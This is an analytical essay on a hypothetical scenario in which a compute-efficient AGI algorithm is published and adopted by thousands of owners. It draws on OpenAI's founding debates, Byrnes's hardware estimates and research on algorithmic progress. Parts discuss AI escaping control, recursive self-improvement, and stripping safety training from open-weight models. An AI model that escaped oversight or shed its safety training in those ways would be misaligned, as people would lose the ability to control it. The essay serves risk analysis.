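# Open-Sourcing an Efficient AGI Algorithm: Its Spread to Many Owners and Its Malicious Use

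## The scenario and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work a person can, including work nobody specifically prepared it for. Definitions differ in emphasis. Fortune (2023) described AGI as machines that can understand or learn any intellectual task a human can. A survey of the field, *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), defines it as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, who can decide what matters, plan an experiment and carry it out. The survey also counts efficiency as part of intelligence, meaning how fast a system adapts and how much energy it uses to do so.

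In one scenario for the arrival of AGI, someone publishes an algorithm that produces AGI on modest hardware. Within weeks or months, thousands of groups are running their own systems, and some use them to do serious harm. Nobody has published such an algorithm, and there is no public sign that one exists. The idea is about as old as OpenAI and grew out of a dispute over the plan for openness that gave the company its name.

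### Algorithm, data, weights and computing power

Four terms are easy to confuse here. The *algorithm* is a learning procedure written as computer code. The *training data* are the examples it learns from, such as text, images or recordings of actions. *Computing power*, or compute, means the chips that carry out the procedure and the electricity that powers them. The *weights* are the very large set of numbers that training produces. In today's systems, the system attempts an example, then the algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to make the next error smaller. After enough repetitions, the weights hold what the system has learned. Anyone who has them can run the system and alter it.

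The four spread differently. Code and weights are files, so copying them costs almost nothing. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016) classed software and knowledge of algorithms as non-rival goods, which one person can use without leaving less for anyone else. Chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, buy and power. Data fall in between, because they can be copied but companies keep many valuable collections to themselves.

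Companies that call an AI model open today mostly mean that it is *open-weight*, so anyone may download its weights, whether or not the developer also releases the training code and data. Anyone who downloads one gets a finished system. In the scenario, an *AGI algorithm* is the procedure for making such a system. Its holder starts without a trained system, supplies data and compute, and ends up with weights that nobody else has.

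### A chain of conditions

Six things have to be true together for the scenario to end in disaster:

1. An algorithm exists that turns data and computation into an AGI.
2. It needs so little hardware that a great many groups already own enough or can rent it.
3. Someone publishes it.
4. Many groups run it and become *owners*: persons, groups, firms or states that each run their own AGI and decide what it does.
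5. Some owners deliberately use their systems to cause serious harm. Their fraction of the total is the *malicious share*.
6. Everyone else, with AGIs of their own, fails to stop them.

The conclusion needs every link to hold, so its probability is the product of six probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier links hold. If every link has a probability of 80%, the conclusion has a probability of about 26%, and at 50% per link it is under 2%. These figures are made up, but they show that a scenario can be unlikely even when each step sounds likely. The links also affect one another. An algorithm that runs on a gaming PC will have far more owners than one that needs a whole data centre, and with more owners, a smaller malicious share is enough to include a few malicious ones.

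Breaking one link does not always prevent harm, however, because theft can replace publication and carelessness can replace malice. Asya Bergal, in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, described a similar case that requires neither publication nor malice. She thought it most likely if safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI, if software rather than compute limits progress, if individuals' computing power grows quickly, and if organisations cannot keep software secret for long, whether because their security is weak or because outsiders go as far as extortion to get it. She based the case on her impression of machine learning, where large organisations made most of the advances and smaller teams soon reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources. She called it an intuition and asked readers whether this class of scenarios deserved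 to be taken seriously.

One reader of Bergal's post objected that before many people can build an AGI, a couple of people will be able to, and one of them probably will, so the world will already have changed by the time many others can. This is a good objection if the capability spreads gradually. Publication weakens it by shrinking the interval between the first builder and the thousandth to the time it takes to download the code and train a system. But the developer can still take as long a head start as it chooses before publishing, and the simple version of the scenario doesn't account for what someone could do with that head start.

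### The quarrel of December 2015

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he thought almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). By December the project was called OpenAI, and its two co-chairs gave an interview to the journalist Steven Levy.

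Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a widely read blog, quoted the interview at length in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?*. In the extract, Levy raised the malicious-use scenario by asking whether OpenAI would be empowering him if he were Dr. Evil and used its work. Musk said that they had debated this quite a bit. Altman answered that most humans are good and that their collective force contains the bad ones. He expected many AIs to stop "the occasional bad actors" in the same way. He feared a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, with nothing to counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it. Bostrom quotes Musk making a similar argument, that the best defence against misuse is "to empower as many people as possible to have AI".

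In his reply, Altman accepted that the technology would exist and be free to all, that many people would run it, and that some of them would be bad. He disagreed only about the outcome, claiming that the rest would stop the bad ones, which Bostrom doubted within months. In the passages that Alexander and Bostrom quote, neither founder mentioned how much hardware Dr. Evil would need.

Alexander's essay of 17 December 2015 opens with a parable. In 1920 a group of wealthy and learned people worry that the first nation to get the atomic bomb will rule the world. They learn that the bomb requires uranium, which a single country could monopolise, so they have their physicists find a design that needs none. Anyone who understands the principle can build it from the parts of a Model T Ford, but a bomb built slightly wrong explodes on the workbench and destroys half the planet. The group declares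 victory over atomic despotism and sends instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

No household in the parable means any harm, and neither do the characters Alexander proposed in place of Dr. Evil. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, and will test for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about that and wants to finish first. Skipping the tests saves years, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. The hope had been that the best researchers would understand the danger and join Dr. Good, but open publication removes that advantage. Once Dr. Good's team publishes the principles, Dr. Amoral can download them and build the AI that the team chose not to build, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace for everyone. Alexander wrote that the right response to Dr. Evil having a superintelligent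 AI (one far beyond human ability) would be to "cry tears of joy", because a villain who could really control the first superintelligence would have solved the harder problem, which is control.

The joke has a serious point about *alignment*, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or owners intend. Writers in 2015 usually called this the control problem. A malicious owner needs an AGI that obeys. If alignment is unsolved when the algorithm is released, a malicious owner's system is as likely to go astray as anyone else's, and the danger is an accident like Dr. Amoral's, with a risk that grows with the number of owners. If the algorithm comes with an alignment method, accidents become rarer, but deliberate misuse becomes practical. Alignment work therefore shifts the danger from owners who cause accidents to owners who intend harm. It may well reduce the danger, but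 it does not rule out the scenario.

Alexander conceded that OpenAI's plan made most sense if AI passed the human level slowly and stayed easy to control, since the question would then be who controls it. He feared a "hard takeoff", in which a program could go from being as clever as a cow in January to proving a famous unsolved theorem by February. He had two reasons to take that seriously. Evolution took some twenty million years to get from horned cattle to hominids with spears, but getting from spears to nuclear weapons took only tens of thousands. And once researchers had the few principles behind cow-level intelligence, he suggested, reaching the human level might take only one line of code that sets the number of simulated neurons to a hundred billion, and adding another zero might produce superintelligence. The first reason is a loose analogy, because much of what happened after the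 spears was the accumulation of culture rather than a change in brains. The second assumes that scaling up only requires changing a number in the code, which has proved the least accurate of his assumptions.

Viktoriya Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported that people in AI safety disagreed about openness, and that many feared a handful of people with the power to create AGI and determine its values. A later essay on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, repeated the case against sharing results with builders who might care less about safety. One commenter on the essay worried most about an arms race between states or criminal organisations that deliberately build a dangerous superintelligence and researchers who build defences against them.

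### Sutskever's email

Alexander's essay reached OpenAI's founders quickly. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, sent Musk a link to it and warned that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and later its chief scientist, replied with a fair summary of the essay, writing that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous "with access to overwhelming amount of hardware" to build the unsafe kind.

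Sutskever did not dispute the argument, and wrote that it would make sense for the company to be less open as it got closer to building AI. The "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". For the time being, sharing everything was still right because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup" less than an hour after Hassabis's message, according to the documents from the lawsuit Musk v. Altman in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). Less than a month after the founders had told Levy that anything they developed would be available to everyone, two of them had privately agreed that this would not hold for the science behind AGI. Sutskever said much the same in public in March 2023, when Fortune quoted him as saying "Flat out, we were wrong" about the company's early openness.

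### Leaked algorithms and open weights

Alexander returned to the subject in August 2026, after Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and more than a hundred other companies had signed a letter supporting open-weight AI. He now called himself neutral. At the end of Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he explained that he and others had objected to OpenAI's original plan because they did not yet know about compute, training or scaling, and assumed that AI would take the form of "algorithms that could simply leak". If that had been true, anyone with an open model could have been their own *frontier* laboratory, one that builds the most capable models of its time. He found the present situation less frightening because people can use an open model but cannot improve upon it.

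OpenAI's account of its own history supports his dates. OpenAI (2024) wrote that it realised only in early 2017 that AGI would take vast quantities of compute, and therefore billions of dollars a year. The company had a motive to stress the expense, because it published this account in a dispute with Musk over why it had adopted a for-profit structure, but the sums that AI companies have raised and spent since then support its claim.

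Still, that memory is a little too simple. In the 2015 essay, Dr. Amoral puts the downloaded plans into "his supercomputer", and Sutskever's unscrupulous builder has hardware to spare. Both men knew that the plans needed a machine to run on, and they pictured a reckless builder who already owned one, which meant few suspects. Their story did not include the condition that the algorithm should run on modest hardware, which raises the number of suspects from a few to thousands.

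Bostrom left the matter open in 2016. He wrote that if everyone has the same algorithms, the remaining differences come from unequal access to computation and data. If hardware is the bottleneck, openness would give more influence to those who are already rich and powerful, because they can buy more chips. If the world already has enough hardware and lacks only a final idea, openness would favour small groups. He gave a toy model of the second case, in which an AI needs *k* key ideas and each idea arrives at a rate *r* per researcher-year. A lone researcher working for *y* years finds any given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and all of them with probability *p*^*k*. For a team of *n* people the exponent becomes −*nry*, and the team's advantage grows with the number of ideas required. With five ideas, ten years and a rate of 0.02, a lone researcher's chance is about 1 in 5,000,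 while a team of fifty is almost certain to succeed. If four of the five ideas are published, the lone researcher's chance rises to about 18%. Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic, but it shows that a series of partial publications can bring a lone researcher within reach of AGI before anyone has released a complete algorithm.

Alexander's phrase about using a model without improving on it should be read narrowly, with "improving" meaning making a more capable model, which takes the compute of a large company. The holder of open weights can still change a great deal. Alexander says that anyone can download a model whose creator trained it not to hack, and retrain it "to hack all day long". He estimates that the best closed models have stayed about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years. He is calm partly because of that lead. If the large companies do learn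 to align their systems, those systems will have six months to give warning and prepare before an equally capable open model appears.

An efficient algorithm would remove the reason for the lead. Its holder could train a system from scratch, choose the data, leave out the safety training instead of having to undo it, and start again if the result was poor. An AGI with the abilities of a human scientist could also do AI research, so the owner could set it to work on its own design. This could lead to *recursive self-improvement*, in which each version is better than the last at making the next. The process might stall because the next idea is hard to find. It might also need more compute than a small owner has, and then the richest owners would pull ahead again, as Bostrom's hardware case implies. Even so, having the algorithm would let an owner attempt self-improvement, which someone who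 had only downloaded a finished model mostly could not do.

Experience with open-weight models is therefore fair evidence of how fast people copy a capable system, how they alter it and what harm they do with it, but weak evidence about a world in which every owner is also a builder. Whether such a world is possible depends first on the hardware. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes gave a 75% probability that one high-end gaming PC of that year would be enough to run a human-level AGI. His estimate does not cover training.

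## How little computing power an AGI might need

In the scenario each owner also has to pay for training. In 2025 Byrnes argued that this would be cheap too.

Researchers measure the computation used in training in *FLOP*, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip (or GPU), can do about 10^15 FLOP a second at its rated speed. If a training run gets 40% of that speed, one chip does roughly 10^21 FLOP in a month (2.6 million seconds). This amount, a *GPU-month*, is a useful unit because a private person can rent it for something like a thousand dollars. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2×10^25 FLOP to train, or 20,000 GPU-months, and that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 FLOP, or 500,000 GPU-months.

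### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, are the wrong kind of algorithm for AGI, and that a kind not yet discovered would need far less computing power. He bases this on the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning system of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, whose connections start out random. The design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change it after the human line split from that of chimpanzees. Yet people with this design invented farming, computers and rockets, which life on the savannah had not prepared them for. Byrnes concludes that a compact learning algorithm that reaches general intelligence exists, whether or not anyone can write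 it down.

Nobody can do this yet. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do, and the simulations that support some of them are toy models with no practical use. Byrnes concludes that researchers have yet to find a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that LLM developers compensate with huge amounts of computation and engineering.

He points out that different learning algorithms get different performance from the same amount of computation, so he regards the performance curves measured for LLMs as irrelevant to other kinds of algorithm. Based on his opinions about what the brain computes, he guesses that one consumer gaming GPU could run a human-level AGI at human speed and could also train it from scratch. Training on a single card might take many months, but he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks, or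 about five GPU-months. He also says that training would take a thousandth of the computation that LLMs took in 2022, which is twenty GPU-months if GPT-4 is the benchmark. The two figures are close enough for a rough guess, and both are so low that he thinks tens of thousands of groups could train such a system.

Byrnes expects that once the new kind of algorithm does anything impressive, only 0 to 30 person-years of research will separate it from superintelligence. The forecast *AI 2027* allowed millions of person-years for the same gap. He attributes the difference to how the systems learn. An LLM learns mostly by imitating human text, so it becomes useful early and then has trouble going beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. Most of the work would go into reaching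 a human level, and much the same process would then carry the system past it. Developers could add neurons, raise the speed and make copies, and if they got stuck they could consult some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain. He puts the time from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence at zero to two years, even without recursive self-improvement.

If Byrnes is right, researchers might publish the decisive algorithm while it still looks like a curiosity applied to toy problems, without anyone having decided whether to release an AGI.

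The cortex is good evidence that such an algorithm exists, but weaker evidence that it would run efficiently on a chip. The cortex's algorithm evolved to run on an enormous number of slow cells working in parallel, and a chip may need many operations to imitate what a cell does naturally. Whether a gaming card is enough depends on how many chip operations it takes to match the brain's computation.

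### How much a brain computes

Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, contains the best-known estimate of the brain's computing rate. One of his methods is to count the signals that pass through synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. A brain's synapses pass on between 10^13 and 10^15 signals a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of one signal, a brain does the equivalent of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. After comparing this with other methods, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He thought there was less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21.

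Carlsmith's central figure is about the rated speed of one H100, so running an AGI on one or a few chips looks plausible. One can estimate the compute needed for training by multiplying the rate by the roughly 10^9 seconds that a thirty-year-old has lived. At 10^13 FLOP per second, the total is 10^22 FLOP, or ten GPU-months, which a hobbyist could pay for. At 10^15, training would take 1,000 GPU-months, a project for a small company. At 10^17, it would take 100,000 GPU-months, a fifth of what Grok 4's training took. His range therefore covers both a world with a great many possible owners and one in which only large firms could train an AGI.

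Byrnes's estimate of five to twenty GPU-months is near the bottom of the range, partly because he thinks people learn inefficiently by the standards of someone trying to build an AGI. In the discussion under *Foom & Doom 1*, one commenter used a mid-range figure of 3×10^23 FLOP for a human lifetime, or 300 GPU-months. They put the cost at about $200,000 in 2025 and expected it to fall to $30,000 five years later.

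Another participant asked why a single lifetime should be the measure, when evolution had vastly more experience to draw on. The commenter replied that evolution was so inefficient that its total experience deserves less weight, though still some. A lifetime is the more relevant quantity for the owners in the scenario, because the published algorithm would take the place of the genome. Its discoverer may have to pay for a long and expensive search, but the people who download it would not.

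FLOP may also be the wrong unit. A third commenter argued that the brain's strength lies in communication across its many connections, and that moving data limits a GPU more than arithmetic does. Estimates in FLOP also leave out storage. If each of the brain's some 10^14 synapses needed one byte, a copy of its connections would fill 100 terabytes, more than the memory of a thousand H100s. An AGI on one gaming card would have to store what it has learned far more compactly. That may be possible, since nobody knows how much of the brain's capacity is redundant.

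### Objections

Critics of Byrnes often say that if a much more powerful kind of AI were possible, somebody would have found it by now. They point out that companies have spent billions looking for better algorithms, and that valuable technologies seldom appear in one sudden step that people could have taken years earlier. Byrnes concedes that such cases are rare, but gives wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat and arguably the nuclear chain reaction as examples. Suitcases are a poor comparison, because no industry was spending heavily to find a better one. His better comparison is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics with a million-dollar prize. Able people have tried for a long time to prove it and failed, yet the proof could still turn out to be short.

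In the most detailed reply, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accepted that a new kind of algorithm might appear, but argued that people would first have an inefficient version and run it on very large clusters, where it would first work. He expected that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone with a much bigger cluster would have automated large parts of AI research. He argued that getting from an algorithm a thousand times less efficient than the brain to one that matches it would take a good deal of further work, even if the algorithm's core were simple. He thought the core of modern LLMs could be explained in thirty pages, yet developers had still needed years to get from there to the models of 2025.

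He also questioned the comparison with games. Programs took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go. He estimated from the records of AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero, that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play took 30 to 300 times more computation. He also saw no reason why developers could not combine a brain-like algorithm with imitation of human data, which would give them useful systems earlier and make the rise in capability more gradual.

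Byrnes answered that a brain-like system would be "impressive" only when it was nearly finished, because many parts of the brain are essential and a system missing any one of them could do nothing that LLMs don't already do better. He also thought imitation would get in the way, because a person who hears something strange asks what it means, whereas an LLM learns to repeat it. Greenblatt replied that people do learn from one another, whether or not this is called imitation, and that developers need only find some use for human data.

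Someone else in the thread argued that because evolution works by small steps that each have to be useful, the brain's algorithm should consist of many innovations (the comment supposed twenty) that each improve a system a little. Researchers might find half of them long before the rest. Another commenter compared the problem to copying a modern steam engine. Engineers developed the engine step by step, but someone who copies it piece by piece may have a machine that does nothing until the last piece is in place. Both points seem right, and which one applies depends on whether researchers copy the brain or develop their own algorithm step by step.

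Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s would build a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has powerful AI. That estimate covers only this scenario, not whether an efficient AGI algorithm will ever exist. His own account ends with such an algorithm, after a period in which only the owners of large clusters have AGI. By the time small owners had AGI, others would already have strong systems and have had time to prepare.

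The same is true if LLMs become AGI first. Byrnes does not believe that any amount of added training will get them there, and he said in 2025 that the question would be settled quite soon. He added that he would still worry about what happened afterwards even if LLMs did discover the new kind of algorithm. Discovery by an LLM would change how well prepared everyone is, but an algorithm that needs little computing power is as easy to copy when an AI finds it as when a person does.

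### Measured progress

Even without a new kind of algorithm, we can expect training to require less computation, because developers of ordinary LLMs reach any given level of performance with less of it every year. This is usually called algorithmic progress. The name is imperfect because, as Epoch AI points out in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, better training data also contribute.

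The standard estimate of how fast language-model algorithms improve comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to fit equations relating a model's error in predicting text to its size, data and date. They estimated that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, so efficiency grew by a little under 3 times a year. The 90% confidence interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, equivalent to yearly gains of about 64 times and 1.5 times. One of the researchers told MIT CSAIL that the method does not measure progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics.

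To deal with real tasks, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first needed a common scale. Most benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, become too easy within months or a few years, so models from different years have often taken different tests. The researchers assumed that a model *m* scores on a benchmark *b* according to

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where *C_m* is the model's capability, *D_b* is the benchmark's difficulty, *α_b* controls how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A single number cannot capture everything a model can do, as they acknowledge, but the fitted values matched most people's sense of which models are better.

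They then estimated how much of each model's capability came from raw computation. They modeled capability as *k* times the logarithm of the training computation plus a term for algorithmic quality, and tracked the quality term over time. The resulting estimate was higher than earlier ones, though broadly consistent with them. Its weak point is *k*, which they had to estimate from families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. They had twelve such models, all from Meta's Llama series. In an appendix, they also compared models of equal capability directly, a method they considered unreliable, and found that the training computation required fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10.

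The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, compared models directly in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper estimates *catch-up* progress, meaning how quickly the training computation needed for a given capability falls once somebody has reached it. This is the relevant rate for a group that wants to build what a large company built last year. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the analysis finds the models that reached the score with less training computation than any before them, and fits a line through them. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median slope is a 16-fold reduction per year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold.

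The slopes vary enormously, with the computation needed falling by a factor of 2 a year at one capability level and 30,000 at another. Some lines have only two or three models on them. A critic commenting on the full post suspected that the result came from two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of computation. MIRI's author removed both and still got 16 and 44 times a year, and the critic withdrew the claim. The result could still be skewed, because developers may train newer models with the tests in mind, and because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, need less training partly because they use more computation each time someone runs them. The author's overall estimate was 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The critic's own forecast for the following year implied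 about 13 times. Both thought 3 times a year was too low for catching up.

### From 500,000 GPU-months to one

These rates can be used to estimate when a very large training run would shrink to something an individual could afford. Training Grok 4 took 5×10^26 FLOP, which is 500,000 times what one H100 does in a month. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, the run fits into one GPU-month after ln(500,000)/ln(*g*) years. The table also gives the time until the run fits into 1,000 GPU-months, which is a hundred chips for ten months and might cost a small company a million dollars.

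| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until the run fits in 1,000 GPU-months | Years until it fits in one GPU-month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.7 | 12 |
| 6 times | 3.5 | 7 |
| 16 times | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| 60 times | 1.5 | 3 |

The performance per dollar of AI chips has doubled roughly every two years. If that continued alongside a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, the price of one GPU-month today would cover the whole run after about nine years, rather than the twelve it would take with algorithmic gains alone.

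The table covers reproducing Grok 4, which is not an AGI by the definition used here. If an AGI took a hundred times more computation, the threefold rate would add another four years. A larger doubt is whether any of these rates can hold over a 500,000-fold reduction, because two years of data are weak evidence about the next twelve. Catch-up progress also depends on someone else being ahead. Small models improve quickly in part because their developers use larger models to write training data for them, which is called *distillation* when the small model learns directly from the large one's output, so a group working with one GPU-month would still need someone else to have used 500,000.

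Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold improvement in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, removed one innovation at a time, and measured how much efficiency fell. Together, the innovations they tested explained less than a factor of 10. They estimated from the literature that other innovations added at most another factor of 10, which leaves most of the improvement unexplained. The group's summary, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes most of the improvement to innovations whose benefit grows with the amount of computation. The main example is the transformer, the design behind all of today's LLMs, which replaced an older design, the LSTM, around 2018. Its advantage over the LSTM is larger in a big training run than in a small one.

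This is bad news for small owners. Two factors of 10 over eleven years amount to about 1.5 times a year, compared with the 2.5 times a year implied by the headline figure. The table also extrapolates from very large training runs down to a single chip, where scale-dependent innovations lose much of their benefit. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats such innovations as weak evidence that past rates don't predict future ones. According to Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities*, the final training run of V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with 30.8 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. V3 became famous for needing so little computing power, but 2.8 million hours is still about 3,800 months on one chip, and the innovations that helped it most work best at large scale.

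Small models also provide direct evidence. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours of training on eight H100s, which costs $73. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes suggests how the 600-fold saving might break down: 6 times from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the program to the chips, and 8 from better data. He says he did not check this closely. If this is roughly right, the improvements other than cheaper hardware cut the cost 100-fold in seven years, or a little under 2 times a year. At that pace, it would take about twenty years before the Grok 4 training run could be done in one GPU-month.

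Some of these gains also have limits, because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time and a number can't be stored in less than one bit. Byrnes estimates that the core learning algorithm has improved by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, excluding the transformer itself and one correction to how developers balance model size against data.

Byrnes considers this consistent with his own view, because he takes it to show that people who try a particular approach quickly get close to the best it can do, and that the big differences lie between approaches. If so, an AGI on a few chips would come from a new kind of algorithm, and the slow improvement of LLMs would give hardly any warning of it. The history of LLMs is equally compatible with no such algorithm being within anyone's reach, so it mainly suggests that getting to a single GPU through gradual improvement would take a long time.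 Getting to 1,000 GPU-months would take much less time on any of these figures, and the scenario does not strictly need anything cheaper, because thousands of companies, universities and criminal groups could find a million dollars.

### Who gains from better efficiency

Small groups are not the only ones to benefit when training becomes cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two effects. They write the performance *p* that a developer gets from an investment of *i* dollars as

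p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where *f_h* converts dollars into computation and *f_a* converts computation into performance. Better chips raise the first function and better algorithms the second. On a graph of performance against investment, either change moves the curve up and to the left. The leftward shift is the *access effect*: a given performance costs less, so more groups can reach it. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy, and in 2021 it cost $5. The upward shift is the *performance effect*: a given investment buys better performance, for the largest developers as well as for everyone else. Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, had described the same pair of effects for algorithms that need fewer examples.

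Pilz and colleagues follow three developers with different budgets as efficiency improves. The largest investor is the first to train a model with a new capability. A medium-sized company reaches it later, and eventually an individual does, but by then the two bigger developers have better models. Dangerous capabilities would spread in the same order, giving the leaders time to find the danger and perhaps to use their stronger models for defence. Leaders have also widened the gap by spending more. The computation used to train the largest models had doubled about every six months since 2010.

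Scale-dependent innovations improve performance a good deal for someone with 500,000 GPU-months and only slightly for someone with one, so the performance effect is large and the access effect small. An algorithm of the kind Byrnes describes would do the reverse if there were a performance ceiling, which is what Pilz and colleagues call a level of ability beyond which extra computation adds little. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that the leaders could barely improve while everyone else caught up. Nobody knows of such a ceiling for general intelligence, and Byrnes himself expects brain-like systems to go far beyond the human level. But if a system as able as a good human scientist is enough to do serious harm, the access effect alone produces the danger, however far ahead the largest developers are.

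In the simple version of the model, every developer gets the same algorithms at the same time, which has not been true for years. OpenAI described the design, data and methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Smaller developers have had to wait for a leak, for an employee to change jobs, or for someone to rediscover the methods, but they would get a published AGI algorithm without this delay.

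## What is published and what control the developer keeps

A developer could publish an AGI algorithm as a few pages of mathematics, as a program ready to run, or as everything needed to repeat its training run. The term "open-source AI" doesn't specify which. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) uses it for models whose architecture and weights are freely available to everyone. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that outsiders cannot rebuild a model from its weights alone. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma) proposes describing the openness of each component separately.

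### What a stranger can do with each part

In the table, "recipe" means the instructions for a training run, such as how to mix the data, which settings to use and what further training to give the system.

| What the developer releases | What a stranger can do with it | What the stranger still lacks | What control the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paper describing the idea | Write a program that carries it out | Tested code, practical details, data, compute | Can hold back the details; a patent, if there is one |
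| Working code | Train new systems and change the procedure | Data, compute, perhaps good settings | Copyright in the code, which a stranger can avoid by rewriting it |
| Training data and recipe | With the code, repeat the developer's run or vary it | Compute | Licence terms |
| Weights | Run the finished system at once and retrain it for other purposes | The means of making a better system from scratch | Licence terms |

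Weights get most of the attention today because training them is expensive. At $1,000 per GPU-month, having GPT-4's weights would save someone about $20 million in training. If Byrnes is right that training an AGI needs five to twenty GPU-months, having its weights would save $5,000 to $20,000. The code would then be worth far more than any one set of weights, because anyone who had it could make as many different systems as they could afford. Data might not be much of an obstacle either. People become competent from one lifetime of experience, and a system that learned as efficiently could probably learn enough from text and video that anyone can collect.

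The difference between publishing a paper and publishing working code may matter more. Greenblatt thought the core of modern LLMs would fit in thirty pages. If the algorithm resembles them, a paper containing only its core would leave outsiders with a lot of work to do. If it works as soon as someone implements it correctly, the paper is nearly as useful as the code.

The law gives the developer some control over all four, but only against people who can be found and sued. Nobel and colleagues explain that copyright in software arises automatically and gives the programmer exclusive rights to copy, distribute and modify the code. It doesn't cover the method, so anyone who understands the program may write another that uses the same method. A patent does cover a method, but the applicant has to publish the method to get one. Licences are weak even when the developer is a large company. Meta's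 terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted them anyway.

### Four routes to the public

With a deliberate release, the developer chooses what to publish and when. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai said in August 2026 that it would hold back the weights of its new model GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Before publication, a developer can wait, ask outsiders to test the system, release only some of the parts or release nothing.

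Ordinary academic publication involves no such decision. Seger and colleagues note that many machine-learning researchers trained in a tradition with strong norms of open publication, and that many personally value open-sourcing. A researcher who finds a better learning algorithm would normally write a paper and put the code online. If the algorithm looked as unimpressive at first as Byrnes expects, reviewers would have no reason to object.

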